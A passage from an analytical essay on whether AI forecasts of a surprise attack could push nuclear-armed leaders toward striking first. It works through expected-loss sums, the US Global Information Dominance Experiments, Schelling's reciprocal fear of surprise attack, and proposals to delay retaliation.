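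Heads of government seem the least likely to trust a machine without question. They tend to be confident in their own judgement, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment the people with the highest scores in practice relied less on AI. But a president would normally hear the forecast from a general or an intelligence chief. In the same experiment, even people with perfect practice scores readily deferred to a human analyst they believed was well trained. A president who distrusts AI could therefore act on an unchecked forecast if a trusted adviser presented it as their own assessment.

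## Whether waiting defeats the purpose of the forecast

Rautenbach's third reason is that a state that waits for its early-warning systems to confirm a forecast loses the benefit it wanted from the forecast. This would apply even if the leader were calm, had working satellites and was suitably skeptical of machines. The argument is correct if the state wanted to strike before the enemy launched. If it wanted the extra time for something else, it can usually start on that immediately while waiting for confirmation.

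### Uses short of a strike

A forecast can speed up its own confirmation. Imaging satellites and the analysts who read their pictures can't watch every base at once. A warning about a particular region or missile brigade lets them look there first, so evidence that might otherwise have taken days to find could arrive within hours.

With a day's notice, a government can also take precautions such as dispersing its bombers and moving the president's successors out of the capital. These steps reduce the damage from a real attack. They may also weaken the case for striking first, because a leader whose weapons and successors would survive an attack loses less by waiting.

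Leaders can also use the forecast to talk to the adversary. In 2022, an American estimate of a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons around Kherson apparently led to warnings to Moscow, not to a strike. An adversary with an innocent explanation, such as an exercise, can give it, and one that was planning a surprise attack learns that it has lost the surprise. But talking may reveal where the intelligence came from, and an adversary that has already decided to attack might do so sooner.

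People who want AI for strategic warning usually describe its purpose broadly. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, say the goal is to give policymakers as much time as possible to respond, whether by deterrence, diplomacy, or offensive or defensive measures. Pre-emption is therefore only one of the purposes. They also want analysts to treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others, which would make checking a normal part of using a forecast.

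### The decision in numbers

Whether a forecast justifies a strike depends on its probability and on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a leader measures losses in arbitrary units, with 0 for a day on which nobody attacks. The other outcomes are:

- The enemy attacks and finds the country unprepared: 100.
- The leader strikes first, and the enemy was about to attack: S.
- The leader strikes first, and the enemy was not about to attack: 90.

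S stands for the damage the country still suffers after a well-timed first strike, mainly from the enemy weapons that survive it. If p is the chance of attack, the expected losses are:

waiting = 100 × p

striking = S × p + 90 × (1 − p)

Striking has the lower expected loss only if p, the chance of attack, is greater than 90 ÷ (190 − S). If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, S might be 40, and p would have to exceed 60 per cent. If the enemy has a strong second-strike force, its submarines would retaliate almost as heavily as if they had fired first, so S might be 95 and the threshold about 95 per cent. Once S reaches 100, p would have to exceed 100 per cent, so no forecast could justify a strike.

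*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the same logic: using nuclear weapons against a state with a secure second-strike force may be irrational because it is so likely to bring devastating retaliation.

Hedging is justified at a much lower chance of attack than striking is. Suppose dispersing bombers and moving the president's successors causes a loss of 0.5 but reduces the loss from an attack by 10. Hedging is then worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. The 8 per cent chance that followed a warning in the earlier example would therefore be enough to justify hedging, but far from enough to justify a strike. The expected loss is 8 from waiting without hedging, 7.7 from waiting with hedging, and 86 from striking, even with S at 40.

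These losses are invented, and different values could change the answer a great deal. The loss from an unnecessary strike matters most. A government might put it far below 90 if the enemy had only a few weapons and the strike would probably destroy nearly all of them.

| Loss if the strike forestalls a real attack (S) | Loss if no attack was coming | Chance of attack above which striking beats waiting |
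|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 95% |
| 40 | 90 | 60% |
| 40 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 40 | 5 | 8% |

To strike on an 8 per cent forecast, a leader would have to think that starting a nuclear war by mistake was only about a twentieth as bad as being attacked. Few leaders seem likely to think that. But the judgements in the middle rows are not absurd, and advisers could sincerely argue for them.

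A leader might also assign a quiet day a loss greater than 0. Someone who believes that war will come next year anyway may set that loss at 20, which lowers the threshold from 60 to 54 per cent when S is 40. This adds a preventive motive to a decision that is supposed to be about an imminent attack.

### What waiting for one more source is worth

In the sums so far, waiting is a final choice, but a leader can wait a few hours and then strike. Suppose the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of attack within a day, the leader believes it, and S is 40. Striking now has an expected loss of 50, compared with 80 for waiting all day, so if those were the only choices, the leader should strike.

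Suppose an agent can report within six hours whether the attack is real, and is always right. If an attack is equally likely at any hour, a quarter of real attacks will come before the report. If the leader strikes only after the agent confirms the attack, the expected loss is 44. This is lower than the expected loss from striking at once, because the leader never strikes unnecessarily. So waiting would not defeat the purpose of the forecast, even for a leader ready to use it for a first strike.

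The more realistic agent described earlier is a poorer source, which would report only half of real attacks and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other cases. If the leader waits six hours for this agent and strikes only if it reports an attack, the expected loss is about 63, so striking at once looks better. Rautenbach is right about this case, but it arises only if the forecast of an attack within the day is believable, a first strike could largely disarm the enemy, and no good source could report in time. If the leader should not have believed the 80 per cent forecast, as with the model trained on simulated crises, a strike based on this calculation would be a catastrophe.

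Satellites and radars can confirm a forecast attack only after launch. A leader who insists on that confirmation can no longer strike first, but bombers that have already left their bases are still safer than they were there.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The American military has publicly promoted AI as a way to get days of warning. NORAD and US Northern Command, which share a commander, began a series called the Global Information Dominance Experiments in December 2020. U.S. Northern Command (2021) describes the first as a table-top exercise that tried out AI alerts about a major military power's movements. The second, in March 2021, tested three AI decision aids in a fictional global crisis involving two such powers. All eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, took part.

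The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021. Two weeks later, General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORTHCOM, told reporters that the gain in warning was "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days" (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). He gave the example of a car park at a place connected with a competitor. Software learns how many cars are usually there and raises an alert when the number changes, and someone then points a satellite at the site. A crowded car park at the White House had been on the KGB's list of indicators.

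General VanHerck, who promoted the system, said the extra time would let him position forces, offer the president ways to deter an attack, and send messages to the adversary. The Watch (2021), a military journal, quotes him as offering "de-escalation options in crisis" and, if it came to fighting, options for defeating the enemy. So he mostly had in mind uses compatible with waiting, although he did not rule out others.

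The claim of "days" refers to time saved in analysis. VanHerck explained that the data came from existing satellites, radars and other sensors, but that analysts had sometimes pored over intelligence for days before sharing it, and software could now examine it within minutes. A commander would learn sooner that something had changed. This could be a large improvement, but it can't give more notice than the adversary's preparations allow. If an adversary can attack one day after the first visible change, a commander gets one day at most.

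It is also unclear how well the alerts worked, because the official accounts give no number of correct alerts, missed preparations or false alarms. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) says that much of the experiment was classified and that it dealt largely with threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. An exercise about supply routes, run against an invented opponent, could show that the software was fast and that the commands could share it, but not how often an alert would mean that a nuclear attack was coming.

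A reporter asked VanHerck whether the system might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which worried people read their fears into the data. He replied that it would do "exactly the opposite", because commanders who learned of a move early could telephone the adversary or position forces instead of reacting late. His point about the telephone is a good one, but he did not address the risk that the adversary might take the movement of forces as a threat.

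The later experiments were mostly about other things. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office relaunched the series in January 2023, according to Dietlin (2023), in *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) lists twelve events, which now had three aims: helping the commands to share data, finding and attacking targets faster, and sharing data with allies. US Central Command told the auditors that techniques from one experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. The auditors also complained that the lessons had not spread widely through the Pentagon.

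A thirteenth experiment followed, and DefenseScoop reported that officials left some of the equipment in the Pacific for real operations. CDAO's undated page *CJADC2* describes the series as quarterly and meant to help American forces "detect, deter, and dominate".

VanHerck had also credited Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, with crucial support. Its descendant, the Maven Smart System, had over 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

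The experiments began with warning and deterrence, but their best-documented successes are in targeting. This gives Rautenbach's argument some support, because a government that buys software to gain time may later find it most useful for attacking. The support is limited, though, because officials can count targets much more easily than wars they deterred, and they have good reasons to keep successful warnings secret. Northern Command also still had an AI system for anticipating "destabilizing activities" when GAO did its audit. And attacking quickly in a conventional war that has already started is very different from starting a nuclear one.

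### When a precaution provokes an attack

The calculation left out a risk that weakens the case for hedging. The adversary may see the hedging and take it for the start of an attack. In July 1914 Russia mobilised its army partly as a precaution, and Germany, whose war plan depended on moving faster than Russia, declared war.

Even slight provocation can cancel the benefit of hedging. In the example, hedging at an 8 per cent chance of attack lowered the expected loss by only 0.3. If the sight of the bombers dispersing raised the chance of attack to more than about 8.3 per cent, the country would have been better off doing nothing. But if the adversary had been hoping for surprise and now gave up, the chance might fall to 7 per cent, and the expected loss would drop from 8 to 6.8. The effect of hedging on the adversary's intentions can easily matter more than the bombers it saves, and a leader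 would have to guess whether it would make an attack more or less likely.

That is a reason to start with precautions the adversary can't see or won't mind. Pointing satellites at a base is nearly invisible, and one of the leader's successors can leave the capital on what looks like an ordinary visit. Loading bombers is less conspicuous than flying them. A government can also tell the adversary what it is about to do and why, though an adversary that expects an attack may not believe it.

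### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can still come close to attacking each other. Schelling began with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might. Applied to two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, the reasoning goes:

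1. Blue and Red both prefer peace to war, but if there is going to be a war, each would rather strike first.
2. Blue thinks there is a small chance that Red will attack.
3. This gives Blue some reason to strike first.
4. Red can work this out, so Red has a reason to fear Blue even if it had none before.
5. Red's fear gives Red some reason to strike first.
6. Blue can work that out too, and its original fear now has a better basis.

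These steps can continue without anyone making a mistake or wanting a war. The danger depends on how much each side gains by striking first, which is 100 − S in the decision example. If S is 95 for both sides, striking first saves only 5 units, so fear gives neither side much reason to attack. If S is 40 for both, striking first saves 60 units, and fear is much more dangerous.

Two forecasting systems could go through these steps very quickly. Suppose Blue and Red each have a system programmed to multiply the odds of an attack by ten when the other side disperses its bombers, and by ten again when it readies its missiles. Blue's system then gives a false alarm.

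| What happens | Blue's estimate that Red will attack | Red's estimate that Blue will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's system gives a false alarm | 8% | 1% |
| Blue disperses its bombers | 8% | 9% |
| Red disperses its bombers | 47% | 9% |
| Blue readies its missiles | 47% | 50% |
| Red readies its missiles | 90% | 50% |

Blue's estimate is now well above the 60 per cent threshold for S at 40, although Red has only reacted to what Blue did. Confirmation would not help much, because Blue's satellites would correctly show that Red had dispersed its bombers and readied its missiles.

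The mistake is in the factor of ten. It might be right on a normal day, when a peaceful state has no reason to disperse its bombers. But once Blue has dispersed its own, a peaceful Red would probably do the same, so Red's dispersal is hardly evidence of an attack. A system that took account of what its own side had just done would keep Blue's estimate near 8 per cent. Engineers could build this in if the software had up-to-date information about its own side's forces, but that may be hard to arrange because militaries guard that information closely.

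Even a perfect correction would not remove the whole increase. The false alarm has become partly true, because it has frightened Red and made it somewhat more likely to strike. The remedy now is for Blue to stop and talk to Red, but a leader can do that only if the forecast hasn't already led everyone to believe that talking is pointless.

### Where waiting costs the most

Waiting is most dangerous for a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy in one attack. Countries usually protect against this by keeping some weapons on submarines at sea, where an enemy can't find and target them. Britain relies entirely on its submarines and keeps one on patrol at all times. In the United States, submarines carry more than half of the warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. A president who waited until a launch was detected, or even until warheads exploded, would still have those weapons.

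Pakistan and North Korea have no comparable force at sea, and India's is small and recent. They protect their weapons mainly by hiding them and moving them around, which works less well as satellites and image-recognition software improve. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan could arrive within minutes, leaving almost no time to detect a launch and respond, so any useful warning has to come before the launch. Rautenbach's argument is strongest for governments in this position.

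States that store their warheads apart from their missiles also take the most alarming precautions. Soon after a worrying forecast, they will bring the two together, which is one of the last steps they would take before an attack.

But a weak state does not necessarily gain by striking first. North Korea could not destroy America's submarines, so its S in a war with the United States would be close to 100 or above it. The stronger side, by contrast, might hope to disarm its enemy, as in the table's row with a threshold of 25 per cent. The weaker side knows this, which is why it fears a surprise attack so much. A forecasting system could therefore be more dangerous in the stronger country than in the weaker one, and knowing about it might make the weaker country more inclined to fire early.

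Leaders may also fear that an attack will kill them before they can give an order. Submarines don't solve this problem, because a surviving missile is useless if nobody has the authority to fire it. North Korea addressed it with a 2022 law that provides for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law also permits nuclear use when the leadership judges that a nuclear attack is close, so North Korea has reserved the right not to wait. Such laws are partly meant to frighten enemies, and may not describe what Kim Jong Un would do.

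Governments have found ways to make waiting easier. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. They also describe a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A Soviet leader who trusted the system had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, although giving launch authority to a junior officer is also dangerous.

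### Proposals to delay retaliation

Some American writers want to make waiting the official policy. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues for replacing launch under attack with "decide-under-attack", an idea it credits to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD. When a warning came, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to retaliate after a delay. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if a real attack killed the president or cut communications.

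The president could also choose which forces to include. Falcone and colleagues suggest readying submarines and land-based missiles while keeping bombers on the ground, so that a false warning does not cause escalation. They think the delay would also discourage an enemy from using a cyberattack to confuse the president during a real strike, because retaliation would no longer depend on a quick decision.

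Much of their case rests on how many weapons would survive. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after the attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. If these findings are right, the United States loses little by waiting, even without counting its submarines.

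Defenders of launch under attack would object that the ability to fire quickly helps deter an attack, because an enemy can't count on destroying missiles that may already have been launched. This objection is reasonable, but it weakens as more of a country's weapons can survive an attack. An enemy that would face retaliation from submarines anyway gains little from knowing that the country will wait to launch the missiles in its silos. The objection would be much stronger for a country with a few dozen missiles and no submarines.

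A more serious problem is that a delayed order could take effect because communications failed before the president could cancel it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a warning on several systems, provoke a delayed order and then cut the president off. They reply that the delay gives time to restore contact, and that other means of communication would still work because no real attack had taken place. This is persuasive in peacetime, but in a conventional war the enemy might already be jamming those links and attacking command posts. If the president then couldn't reach the crews, they would follow their orders and start a nuclear war. The operator who shot down flight 752, by contrast, broke a rule by firing when communications failed.

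A possible fix is to require both an explosion and a loss of contact, as Perimeter did. If American crews could carry out a delayed order only after detectors had registered nuclear explosions on American territory, a false warning and a broken link would not be enough to cause a launch. The detectors and their links to the crews would have to survive the attack. Building them to do so would cost money, and their survival could never be certain.

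A policy of delaying retaliation would help a president who is afraid of losing the country's weapons or of dying before giving an order. It would do less for a president who wants to destroy the enemy's missiles before they fly, because that motive remains even if the country's own forces are safe. The policy also takes effect when there is a warning that missiles are on their way, and a forecast comes before that. A government would therefore need a separate rule against striking first because of a forecast.
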